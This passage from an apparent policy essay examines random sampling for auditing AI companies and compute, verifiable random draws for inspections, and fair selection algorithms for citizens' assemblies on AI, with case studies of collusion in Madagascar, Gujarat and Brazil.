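| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 1% | 29,956 |

A weak test is still useful if it almost never accuses an honest company. Guo and colleagues saw no false alarms, but they had tested only a few thousand answers, so they used a statistical model to estimate the rate, which was below 1 in 100,000. They suggest running about 3,000 audits a day and flagging a company only if it fails more than three, so an honest company would practically never be flagged. If each audit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a cheating company, that company would be flagged on about 35 percent of days. Its chance of avoiding a flag for a whole month would be about two in a million.

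This arithmetic works against companies that cheat to save money, because they have to cheat often to make it worthwhile, but a lab with something more serious to hide may need only a few bad records.

### Sampling chips instead of records

An earlier plan applied the same reasoning to hardware. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips save a fingerprint of the model in their memory at random times. Inspectors would pick chips at random, examine them, and ask the owner to show which training run had produced each fingerprint. To catch a forbidden run with probability *p*, they would have to examine at least

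*s* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*) × *T*<sub>m</sub>/*T*

chips in each inspection period, where

*q* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − *e*<sup>−*fT*<sub>m</sub></sup>).

*H* is the amount of computation in the run, *a* is what one chip can do in a day, and *T* is the length of the run in days, so the run occupies *H*/(*aT*) chips. Dividing by *C*, the number of chips the owner has, gives the share of them used in the run. The bracketed term is the chance that a chip has saved at least one fingerprint during an inspection period of *T*<sub>m</sub> days, if it saves *f* fingerprints a day on average. So *q* is the chance that one randomly chosen chip reveals the run. The first fraction in the formula for *s* is the usual sample size, and *T*<sub>m</sub>/*T* spreads that sample over the length of the run.

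Shavit considers a run that would take one Nvidia H100 chip about 115,000 days. Spread over a year, it occupies 314 chips. If the owner has 100,000 chips and each saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, *q* is about 0.3 percent. Inspectors need to check 771 chips a year, or about 63 every 30 days, for a 90 percent chance of catching the run.

Owners could defeat this by splitting the run. If ten companies of that size each lent about 31 chips, inspectors who examined 771 chips at just one company would catch the run only about 20 percent of the time. Shavit proposed treating all the owners as one, which here means taking about 7,700 samples across the ten companies. For a worldwide stock of 10 million faster chips, Shavit estimated 232,000 samples a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

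The plan relied on security features inside chips, which the owner could tamper with and which many chips already on the market lacked. The 2026 designs record traffic on the cables instead, so they don't require trust in the chips.

### When the draw has to be public

An inspector that doesn't have to justify its choices to anyone else can make them in secret. AFTUNE's customers generate random numbers on their own computers and don't tell the provider until the provider has committed. A customer who does this badly harms only itself. A government inspecting a rival's data centres is in much the same position, and may prefer to follow a tip instead of a random number.

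A verifiable draw matters when other people rely on the inspector to be fair. Under the Illinois law, a lab hires its own auditor, who may want to be hired again next year and could pick harmless records. A government agency could excessively check a lab it dislikes. Each check takes staff time and computing power from the lab, even if the agency never sees the contents. The agency could also choose the kinds of record that tend to cause false alarms, if it knew which those were.

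If the lab and the auditor each contribute a number to the random seed, neither can rig the selection alone, but they could rig it together by agreeing on the numbers in advance. To prevent this, the seed should come from a source that neither controls, such as drand. At midnight, the lab publishes a Merkle root of the day's hashes and the number of entries. The drand output due ten minutes later determines which records are selected. Anyone can work out which entries the auditor has to examine, without seeing their contents. As in any draw, records missing from the list can't be selected.

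### Publicity and surprise

When the seed and the list are both public, the operator also learns what the inspector will examine. This does no harm for committed records, which the lab can no longer change, but it can ruin the inspection of a data centre. If a beacon output at 9:00 on Monday selects site 4 and the inspectors arrive on Tuesday, the lab has a day to stop a forbidden program and clear the chips. Operators of the other sites also learn that they won't be inspected until the next draw.

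Inspectors can therefore avoid much of the conflict by recording live activity. If taps hash a deployment's traffic every minute, a draw at 9:00 can cover everything up to 8:59. Frequent draws would also let the lab delete unselected traffic sooner, but nobody could then re-examine that traffic with better software. Cankaya considers the chance to re-examine a strength of keeping old records.

Jin and colleagues warn that audits during a training run can reveal how often the customer checks and which parts it favours. The provider can then cheat where checks seem less likely. They recommend auditing only after all the commitments are in, or else changing strategy often. If a public draw gives every record the same chance of selection, there is no preference to reveal. But an inspector who uses up a quarter's checks in the first month still leaves the lab unchecked for the other two.

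For site visits, the inspector can keep the draw secret and prove it afterwards with a verifiable random function (VRF). The inspector first registers a public key and publishes the selection rule. Each Monday, the inspector feeds the date and that morning's beacon output into the function. The result determines which site to visit, and the inspector publishes the result and its proof after the visit.

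The beacon output is essential because, if the input were only the date, an inspector could generate keys in private until one sent the first visit to a site it wanted to target. With 20 sites, that would take about 20 tries. The beacon output doesn't exist yet when the inspector registers the key, so the inspector can't test keys in advance. A secret number that the inspector commits to beforehand could replace the VRF key, but each draw would need a new number, while a single key can last for years. The rules should set a deadline for publishing every week's proof, whether or not a visit took place.

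If the only worry is that the inspector might single out one of a lab's sites, a coin flip with the roles reversed is enough. The inspector commits to a number, and the lab replies with its own. The inspector then knows which site the two numbers select, but the lab finds out only when the inspector arrives at the site and reveals the committed number.

An inspector can also make the draw in public and arrive before the operator can react. This requires staff close to every site, such as the resident evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft, who could start five minutes after the seed appears. A lab can stop a program in seconds, so inspectors may not find it running, but five minutes isn't enough to remove a room full of undeclared chips. Counting chips needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access.

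Automated checks can give far less notice. Cankaya describes memory challenges, in which a device asks a server for data from unpredictable places in its memory and times the reply. Local memory responds in roughly a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server adds one or two microseconds. A slow reply would suggest that the server's memory holds something other than what the lab declared. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

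An inspector doesn't have to announce itself to inspect a deployment that is open to paying customers. Guo and colleagues' auditor poses as an ordinary user and reveals itself only after it has received an answer and the company has committed to the numbers behind that answer. The inspector could use a VRF to choose whom to query and when, so that it can later prove it didn't single out one company. It can't pose as a customer for models that only a lab's own staff use, so for those it needs tap records or a visit.

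| Method | When the operator learns the choice | When outsiders can check the draw | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public seed after the records are fixed | Immediately, but too late to change them | Immediately | Past logs, including those of internal deployments |
| VRF with later proof | When the inspector arrives | After the visit | Sites, and deployments without taps |
| Public seed with very short notice | Minutes before the inspection | Immediately | Hardware at sites with resident inspectors |
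| Disguised customer | After the model has answered | Afterwards, if a VRF chose the queries | Deployments that anyone can pay to use |

Even when the draw is secret, site operators can learn from a visit when the next one might happen. If they know that the inspector makes exactly one visit a week, then after a visit on Tuesday they know that no site will be inspected again until at least the following Monday. The inspector could instead hold a secret draw every day, with a 1 in 7 chance of ordering a visit. Visits would still average one a week, but a site inspected on Tuesday would be as likely as any other to be inspected on Wednesday.

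## Selecting the members of a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings ordinary people together, typically for several days, to hear experts, discuss a question and recommend a policy. Most people decline an invitation to take part. Because organisers can't force anyone to attend, they usually invite thousands of people at random and then choose a panel from those who volunteer.

### Where chance comes in

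Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households before it met in 2020 and got about 1,700 volunteers for 110 seats. That is a response rate of just under 6 percent, and rates of a few percent are normal. People who accept also differ from people who don't. College graduates, for example, are more likely to volunteer, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021).

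Organisers use quotas to correct for differences between the volunteers and the population. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, imagine a country where 18 percent of people are not very concerned about climate change. A quota might require a panel of 100 to include 16 to 20 of them. If they made up only 5 percent of the volunteers, a simple lottery would seat about five.

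| Stage | Who decides | What chance decides | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations | The organiser | Which addresses get a letter | Leave areas off the address list |
| Volunteering | The people invited | Nothing | Urge friendly people to accept |
| Quotas | The organiser | Nothing | Pick categories that favour one side |
| Panel draw | A selection algorithm and a seed | Which of the panels that meet the quotas will sit | Steer the seed, or lie about one's traits |
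| Dropouts | The members | Nothing the organiser controls | Persuade members to leave |
| Alternates | The organiser | Sometimes who fills the seat | Fill the seat with an acquaintance |

Outsiders normally can't check who received an invitation, but organisers can use a public seed for that stage too. In Chile, organisers used a randomness beacon to draw city blocks.

Ireland's national assembly of 2016 to 2018 recruited its members door to door. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Recruitment of the 99 Citizen Members and Substitutes of the Citizens’ Assembly*, interviewers went to randomly chosen areas, started at a random address and tried every *n*th house until they had filled their quotas. The full assembly needed 48 men and 51 women, and 32 of these members had to be aged 55 or over. The assembly did not pay its members, and acknowledged that they might therefore have a stronger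 civic interest than a representative sample. It also excluded members of parliament, journalists, market researchers and anyone from an advocacy group on its topics. An assembly on AI would have to decide whether a lab's employees and shareholders can be members.

### Why quotas make chances unequal

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a panel of ten must include two people who are less concerned about climate change and eight who are more concerned. Only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned. Those four share two seats, so each has a 50 percent chance of selection, while the other 96 share eight seats and have about an 8 percent chance each. Any method that evened out these chances would break the quotas.

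Real assemblies set quotas in several categories, and the quotas interact. Suppose a panel of two must contain one woman and one man, one under 50 and the other over 50. Seven people volunteer: three younger women (Ana, Bea and Cleo), two older men (Don and Ed), an older woman (Fay) and a younger man (Gus). Each younger woman can sit with either older man, which makes six possible panels. Fay can sit only with Gus, which makes a seventh. If the organiser picks one of the seven panels at random, Don and Ed each have a 43 percent chance of a seat, but Fay and Gus each have only a 14 percent chance.

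Older selection methods filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. They usually found a valid panel, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being selected. In their 2021 paper, Flanigan and colleagues instead calculate the fairest possible lottery over valid panels and then draw from it. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, raises the lowest chance in the pool as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the example, it picks Fay and Gus a quarter of the time, which leaves the younger women with a 25 percent chance each and Don and Ed with 37.5 percent each. Giving Fay and Gus a higher chance would push at least one of the younger women below 25 percent.

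Nobody can list every possible panel for a real assembly, because there are more ways to choose 100 people from 1,000 than there are atoms in the universe. LEXIMIN starts with a few valid panels and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then adds the panel that would improve the lottery most and recalculates, repeating this until no new panel would help. This works because a fairly small set of panels is always enough to make individual chances as equal as they can be.

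Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an older method on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4 percent. The older method gave at least one of them a chance of 0.03 percent or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 percent. In the median assembly, the older method gave 46 percent of the pool a lower chance than the minimum under LEXIMIN.

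By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used the LEXIMIN algorithm to select more than 40 panels. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) reports that Germany's national assembly on nutrition used a fair selection algorithm from the paper that presented LEXIMIN.

Quotas can guarantee some volunteers a seat before the draw begins. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, examined nine real pools and found that in four of them the quotas guaranteed at least one person a seat under any selection method. For example, if a pool contains only one person from a group that must have a seat, that person is always selected.

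### A public draw from 1,000 panels

Few people could follow LEXIMIN's calculations, but organisers can separate them from the final draw. Baharav and Flanigan describe how the organiser turns the lottery into a numbered list of panels, usually 1,000 and often with repeats, and publishes it with the names masked. Volunteers count the panels they are on and divide by 1,000 to get their chance of selection. Fay would count 250, which gives her a 25% chance. The organiser then picks the panel by drawing a number from 000 to 999 in public, for instance with three sets of numbered balls.

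A beacon can replace the balls if the rule turns its output into a number from 000 to 999. This suits an assembly whose members live in many countries.

A public draw shows that the organiser didn't hand-pick the panel from the list, but not that the masked entries are all real people who received a random invitation. The organiser could commit to the full pool before the draw and let each volunteer confirm their own entry. This wouldn't expose invented volunteers, because no real person would be checking those entries, so an auditor would have to contact a random sample of the pool.

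The individual chances also don't show who sits with whom. Suppose half the pool likes the AI labs, half dislikes them and everyone has a 10 percent chance of selection. The list might contain 1,000 mixed panels, or 500 panels of supporters and 500 of critics. Every volunteer would appear on 100 panels either way, and the average number of supporters would be the same. But with the divided list, anyone who could choose between two or three seeds could probably choose which side fills the panel. The organiser should therefore also run the list-making program from a public seed, on the pool it has already committed to, so that an auditor with access to the pool can reproduce the list.

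### Spreading the draw over more panels

Because LEXIMIN uses a small set of panels, it can accidentally prevent certain combinations of people from ever occurring on a real panel. In the example, it can achieve its target chances with only five of the seven panels, and Ana then never sits with Ed.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, published in April, propose making every valid panel equally likely. This gives the lottery the greatest possible entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Anyone can understand the idea: draw names from the pool, check the quotas, and start again if the panel fails. That would take far too long, so their algorithm, MaxEntropy, counts how many valid panels remain after each possible choice. Ana is in two of the seven panels, so the algorithm includes her with a probability of 2/7. If it does, one valid panel remains with Don and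 one with Ed, and each is equally likely. If it doesn't, it moves on to Bea, who is in two of the remaining five.

MaxEntropy found a panel for 78 of 86 real assemblies within 20 minutes. Its panels contained about 11 percent more distinct combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's. De Azevedo and Gölz also hid one set of quotas at a time from the algorithms, such as those for age, and checked how often a panel met them anyway. In many cases, none of the panels LEXIMIN could choose met the hidden quotas, while MaxEntropy gave every panel that met them some chance of being chosen. This matters for an assembly on AI because organisers can't set a quota for everything that might affect a member's views, such as having lost a job to automation.

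MaxEntropy gives people less equal chances of being selected than LEXIMIN does. Across 47 assemblies, the lowest chance any individual had was a median of 0.8 percent with MaxEntropy and 5.2 percent with LEXIMIN. A slower version keeps LEXIMIN's individual chances but spreads them over as many panels as it can, which recovers nearly all the variety. De Azevedo and Gölz got it to work for 48 assemblies, and are adding plain MaxEntropy to Panelot, a free website for selecting panels.

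A public draw can also use MaxEntropy, but it needs a longer list of panels. With a pool of 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 randomly generated panels, the share of panels that include any given volunteer will almost certainly be within 2.5 percentage points of that volunteer's chance of selection under MaxEntropy, and this holds for every volunteer at once.

### What a steered seed buys

Suppose 30 percent of a large pool favour an AI lab, and the organiser draws 100 members without quotas. An honest draw selects 30 sympathisers on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. Someone colluding with the lab who can choose among several seeds will pick the one that selects the most sympathisers.

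| Seeds to choose from | How someone might get that choice | Sympathisers on the best panel, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An honest draw | 30 |
| 2 | One last revealer in a commit-reveal draw | 33 |
| 16 | Four last revealers acting together | 38 |
| 1,000 | Complete control of a draw from a list of 1,000 ordinary panels | 45 |
| 1 million | Grinding a long seed that a program turns directly into a panel | 53 |

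Repeating the selection a million times would produce a panel on which the lab's sympathisers have a majority, and a computer could do this quickly if the selection method were simple. A fixed list of 1,000 panels limits the damage, because even someone who controls the draw completely can only pick the panel on the list that suits them best.

To rig the selection, the lab needs people who can influence the seed, and it has to know which volunteers are on its side. Only the organiser holds the volunteers' questionnaires, so the lab also needs an insider there, unless it can identify volunteers from the masked list and look them up online.

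Manipulating the invitations would achieve much less than manipulating the final draw, so the final draw needs the strongest protection. The share of sympathisers among 30,000 randomly chosen addresses hardly varies from draw to draw, and choosing the best of 16 seeds would raise it only from 30 percent to about 30.5 percent.

Quotas help if they cover attitudes to the lab. If the panel must contain between 28 and 32 people who favour the lab, no seed can produce a panel with more than 32. The attacker could still prefer the panel with the most persuasive 32, and an organiser who sympathised with the lab could publish a list of panels that all had 32. To address this skew, Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia suggest also requiring the average number of supporters across all panels to match their share of the population, which here means 30.

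Quotas on age, gender or education help very little. Suppose the panel must have 50 men and 50 women, and 40 percent of the men in the pool favour the lab but only 20 percent of the women. The standard deviation of the number of sympathisers falls from 4.58 to 4.47, and the best of 16 seeds still gives a panel with about 38 of them. Even if half the men and only a tenth of the women favoured the lab, the panel would have 37. The quota has little effect because most of the variation is among people of the same gender, who are still chosen at random.

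### Volunteers who misstate their traits

An attitude quota works only if people answer honestly. In the panel of ten on climate policy, a concerned volunteer has an 8 percent chance of a seat. By claiming to be less concerned, that volunteer joins a group that now has five people and two seats, and the chance rises to 40 percent. If the volunteer is selected, the concerned side also gets a ninth seat. Organisers can check someone's age against an identity card, but they have no such way to check an opinion. An attitude quota is the one that would best protect an AI assembly from a steered seed, but it is also the easiest to cheat, since a lab's supporters can describe themselves as critics.

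LEXIMIN can make lying even more rewarding. Suppose a panel of ten must have exactly five graduates and exactly five people who are worried about AI. Of 200 volunteers, 180 are worried graduates, ten are unworried graduates and ten are worried non-graduates. Every volunteer fits at least one description, so a panel of ten can meet both quotas only if no member fits both, which leaves the 180 worried graduates with no chance of selection.

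Then one of them claims to be an unworried non-graduate. A panel that includes this person also has room for one worried graduate. LEXIMIN is designed to raise the lowest chances of selection, and the only way to lift the other 179 above zero is to seat the liar, so it puts the liar on every panel. Each of the 179 gets a chance of about 0.6 percent, while the liar's chance rises from zero to 100 percent. Flanigan and colleagues proved that this can happen in a pool of any size.

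The opposite approach, Minimax, keeps the highest chance of selection as low as possible. This limits what people can gain by lying, but it can leave some people with no chance. In the example with Fay and Gus, nobody needs more than a one-in-three chance. Under Minimax, every lottery that stays within this limit is equally good, including one that gives Cleo no chance.

Baharav and Flanigan combine the two aims in an algorithm called Goldilocks. It makes the following sum as small as possible:

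highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance.

The first fraction grows when somebody's chance is too high, and the second grows when somebody's is too low. For the seven volunteers, the four methods give these chances:

| Method | Each younger woman | Each older man | Fay and Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 25% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Minimax | 22% on average, but possibly 0% for one | 33% | 33% |
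| Goldilocks | 23% | 35% | 30% |
| MaxEntropy | 29% | 43% | 14% |

On seven of the nine real pools, Goldilocks kept the highest and lowest chances of selection within 10 percent of their best possible values. Baharav and Flanigan also tested a volunteer who lies by claiming whichever traits are scarcest in the pool. In a case where the original quotas had guaranteed someone a seat, doubling the pool by copying everyone in it reduced the gain from lying under Goldilocks, but not under a simplified LEXIMIN. Sending out more invitations can therefore reduce the gain from lying, but only with a suitable algorithm. De Azevedo and Gölz proved that, under certain assumptions about the pool, MaxEntropy also resists this kind of lying as well as any method can.

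Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that people misreport their traits, usually by claiming to belong to a more marginalised group whose membership is hard to verify. So far they seem to act alone, but a lab with millions of users could coordinate its supporters by telling them which answers to give. Even if a tenth of the pool conspired, the most any one of them could gain under Goldilocks would shrink as the pool grew, provided every type of volunteer was common enough. Under LEXIMIN, it might not shrink.

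### Dropouts and alternates

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members withdraw or fail to appear. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) collected records from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada for *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out most often. A panel that met every quota when it was drawn may therefore miss several by its first meeting.

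Organisers choose alternates in advance because it is usually too late to find new people once members drop out. Some select a whole second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others seat extra people from groups in which they expect dropouts. Assos and colleagues use past records to estimate each member's risk of dropping out, simulate many sets of dropouts and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. On real data, this method kept panels closer to their quotas with fewer alternates than the usual methods.

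But their method doesn't use a lottery to choose among the alternates. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, point out that the algorithm always picks the best set if there is a single best one, and that it often gives people a 100 percent chance of being chosen. Nobody can then manipulate the choice through a random seed, but whoever supplies the dropout estimates can influence it. For example, raising the estimated dropout risk for one group would bring in more alternates like them.

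Gambhir and colleagues propose starting with a larger panel that should still be representative after people leave. The organiser sets a minimum and a maximum chance of selection for every volunteer, and the algorithm allows for dropout rates that differ from the estimates by a set amount. A final random step turns the algorithm's output into a panel, so the organiser can again use a public seed. Stricter limits on individual chances make the panel less representative after dropouts, roughly in proportion.

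### How seven seats escaped the draw in Ireland

The Irish Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of Members* records 53 replacements for an assembly of 99, including 20 for people who had agreed to join but never attended a meeting. The assembly had recruited 99 substitutes at the start, but kept looking for more as members left.

Thirteen new members joined Ireland's Citizens' Assembly in time for its January 2018 weekend on how the country holds referendums. A recruiter at RED C, the polling company responsible for finding members, had recruited seven of them by phone through friends and family instead of knocking on randomly chosen doors. The Irish radio station Newstalk quoted RED C's audit, in which the recruiter admitted asking them whether they knew anyone who fitted the criteria. The seven could therefore have met every quota even though none of them was chosen at random.

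The assembly's secretariat discovered the problem through a randomised check of the recruitment, after the members had voted. In its public statement, the Citizens' Assembly said it could no longer determine the majority view on four questions. Two of those proposals had passed with 51 and 52 percent. With the help of the last four revealers, a lab would gain about eight seats, so a steered seed could affect decisions as close as these Irish votes.

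There is no sign that the recruiter wanted to influence the votes, and the seven attended only that one weekend, long after the assembly had finished its work on abortion. The breach still damaged trust in that work. WLR FM's *Citizens' Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report* quotes the Pro Life Campaign as saying the breach put a "question mark" over whether to hold the abortion referendum, and TheJournal.ie's *Dáil descends into row over Citizens' Assembly recruitment criticism* describes a shouting match in parliament.

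A better algorithm or seed wouldn't have helped, because the recruiter bypassed the random stage. Drawing enough alternates along with the original panel would at least have reduced the need to improvise replacements over Christmas. The organiser would then have to keep the alternates' order secret, or draw again for each vacancy, to avoid the IETF's problem of members knowing who would replace them.

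### Proposals for an assembly on frontier AI

Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang called for the United Nations to commission a global deliberation on AI (Fortune, 2023). They wanted groups that included leaders in AI and in participatory democracy to design and organise it, and former members of citizens' assemblies to help govern it. These groups would presumably set the quotas, so any AI companies with seats in them could influence whether the panel has a limit on members who favour those companies.

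Landemore and Tang, who is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, returned to the idea this September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development. Their essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), compares the labs and governments to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather share the stag, but will chase a hare if it expects the others to leave. Landemore and Tang conclude that the labs and governments need coercion less than they need assurance, in the form of verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are engaged by the labs and judge them against the labs' own thresholds can't reassure a rival. Landemore and Tang instead propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments.

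Other proposals give assemblies different tasks. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants both local assemblies and global deliberation, and was designing a toolkit for the local ones in September. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries on safety, the economy, rights and shared global problems, with an open ledger of every hearing, vote and expert brief.

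Splitting the work among small juries would make each one easier to bias. If 30 percent of the pool favours a lab, the most favourable of 16 seeds for the lab gives its sympathisers 11 or 12 seats on a jury of 25, which is nearly half, compared with 38 percent on a panel of 100. For every jury, the ledger should therefore also include the commitment to the pool, the quotas and the seed.

Critics question whether an assembly is the right tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers studying AI and democracy focus too much on sortition and deliberation, and should study the lasting groups through which citizens already act together. Another objection is that experts disagree about the technical forecasts needed to decide how much AI risk to accept, so an assembly's conclusions after a few months of hearings may reflect which experts were persuasive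 more than what the public wants.

Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which supports citizens' assemblies, says that a global process with in-person meetings in as many countries as possible would be right if there were a few years to spare, but that there may not be. A rushed organiser would have a smaller pool, in which each liar has more influence, and would have less time to check how recruiters found people.

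A good address list can give everyone a roughly equal chance of an invitation, but the quotas then make some volunteers several times as likely to be selected as others. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* therefore needs qualifying where it describes sortition as giving every person "a roughly equal chance" of selection. An organiser who promised equal chances and then published a list of 1,000 panels would seem to have broken that promise, because readers could count how many panels included each volunteer. It is better to explain the inequality before publishing the list.

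For a global assembly, inviting people may be harder than drawing the panel. Even Germany has no central address list that organisers can use. Municipalities hold the records, so organisers first draw a limited number of towns and then people within them. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, by Gölz, Maly and colleagues, addresses how to do this while keeping everyone's chance of selection equal. A global organiser would depend on governments for such records, or on local recruiters where no reliable records exist.

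The United States and China could each contribute a number to a Unicorn draw and be sure that the other hadn't manipulated the seed. But neither would know whether the other had supplied a complete list of its citizens, or whether the people who answered the door were the ones drawn.

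## Collusion that a sound seed does not prevent

At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, a computer is supposed to assign each import declaration to a customs inspector at random, so that the brokers who file declarations can't pick an inspector who overlooks undervalued goods. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues found in *Corruption in Customs* (2021) that about one declaration in ten had bypassed the random assignment. Certain inspectors received certain brokers' declarations far more often than chance would predict, cleared them faster and reported less fraud. The most likely explanation is that brokers bribed the IT staff or the port manager, though nobody observed any payments.

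In November 2017 the customs service handed the draw to an outside company, GasyNet, and the suspicious pairings almost vanished, but they returned about four months later. IT staff had learned to switch off the automatic notice to GasyNet about new declarations, so about 7 percent of declarations never entered the draw. Chalendard and colleagues found these missing declarations by comparing the ones GasyNet had assigned with the ones customs cleared. GasyNet's assignments still looked random. The most suspect of the missing declarations should have brought in more than twice as much tax as they did.

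### Ways round a fair result

Suppose an inspector of AI labs has a perfect seed and a complete list. Colluders can still interfere once the draw is over.

| What colluders do | Who must take part | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Leak the selection | One person who knows it, and the lab | Tell few people, as late as possible |
| Skip the visit or soften the report | The visiting team or its managers | A deadline for publishing each result, and a second team that repeats some checks |
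| Replace the chosen auditor or panel member | Whoever grants exemptions, and sometimes the person leaving | A replacement rule fixed before the draw, with published reasons |
| Bribe or threaten panel members | Enough members to change the vote | Anonymity, short service and criminal penalties |
| Control the briefings | The organiser or its experts | Opposing sides that each present a case |
| Ignore the findings | The body with the power to act | A legal duty to respond in public by a set date |

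A leak needs fewer people than any other form of collusion. A VRF hides the chosen site from outsiders, but someone in the inspector's office has to know it, and whoever books the travel may have to know it too. If ten people know and each has a 1 percent chance of telling the lab about any given visit, the lab gets a warning before almost 10 percent of visits. If only three people know, it gets a warning before about 3 percent.

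An inspector may skip visits even if nobody offers a bribe. *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?* (Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky, 2025) models an agency that audits its purchasing officers at random. At the best audit rate, dishonest officers avoid the choices that could trigger an audit, so the agency would pay to audit only honest ones. It is then tempted to save money by skipping the audits, which removes the threat that deterred the dishonest officers. Estache and colleagues suggest giving the job to independent auditors. A legislature could similarly fix the number of lab inspections and pay for them in advance, so that a few years without detected violations don't lead to cuts.

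Bribery is cheapest when a vote is close. If a panel of 100 would vote 52 to 48, a lab needs to buy only three members to reverse the result. Estache and colleagues discuss a committee rule called random dictatorship. Each member privately reports a choice, and a third party carries out one drawn at random. Under this rule, bribing three members would raise the lab's chance of winning by only three percentage points. But a single eccentric member could decide the outcome, which makes the rule a poor fit for a citizens' assembly. It might work better for a small group of auditors who have all examined the same records.

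### Gujarat: auditors assigned by lot

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, as AI developers will under the Illinois law. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up their measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely read them. Industry asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator never acted on them.

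Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the experiment changed four things:

1. The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees.
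3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut false passes by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

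Random assignment stops a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, and it stops auditors from winning customers by being lenient. But it doesn't make an auditor do the work. If the fee is below the cost of taking measurements, an auditor still profits from inventing them, and a plant can still offer a bribe once it knows which auditor it has been assigned. Duflo and colleagues therefore regard the four changes as complementary. They had too few plants to test each one separately.

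Two non-randomised comparisons in their data hint at the effects of two of the parts. Reported pollution had been falling at the plants with assigned auditors, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. Repeat visits seem to have mattered too, since auditors who had recently had one of their plants rechecked reported more accurately at plants under the old system.

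Auditors in both groups arranged their visits beforehand, so a plant could have switched on its filters just for the day. An AI lab could similarly comply only for a site visit. Repeat checks should be easier to interpret for compute logs than for pollution, because a committed log doesn't change between visits. If a second team rechecks a random 20 percent of an auditor's findings, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of those ten rechecked.

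### Brazil: municipalities drawn for audit

In 2003 Brazil's comptroller general began drawing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. By February 2015 the office had held 40 lotteries and carried out 2,241 audits. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) describes what happened after each draw. The office randomly selected projects to examine, such as a school building or a purchase of medicine, and sent 10 to 15 auditors for one or two weeks. The auditors could not switch to other projects on their own authority. They were well paid and had been hired through a competitive exam, and they worked in teams, which made it harder to bribe one of them quietly. The office published every report online and sent copies to prosecutors, the police and the local council.

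Some municipalities were drawn more than once, so Avis and colleagues could compare places that had been audited before with places facing their first audit. The previously audited places had 8 percent less corruption, and an audit raised the chance of later legal action by 20 percent. Both groups had been equally likely to be drawn, so the 8 percent measures the effect of having been audited before and excludes any deterrent effect the lottery had on every municipality. In Avis and colleagues' model, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72 percent of the reduction, and voters removing corrupt mayors accounts for much less.

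A separate experiment changed only the risk of being drawn. In May 2009 the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent.

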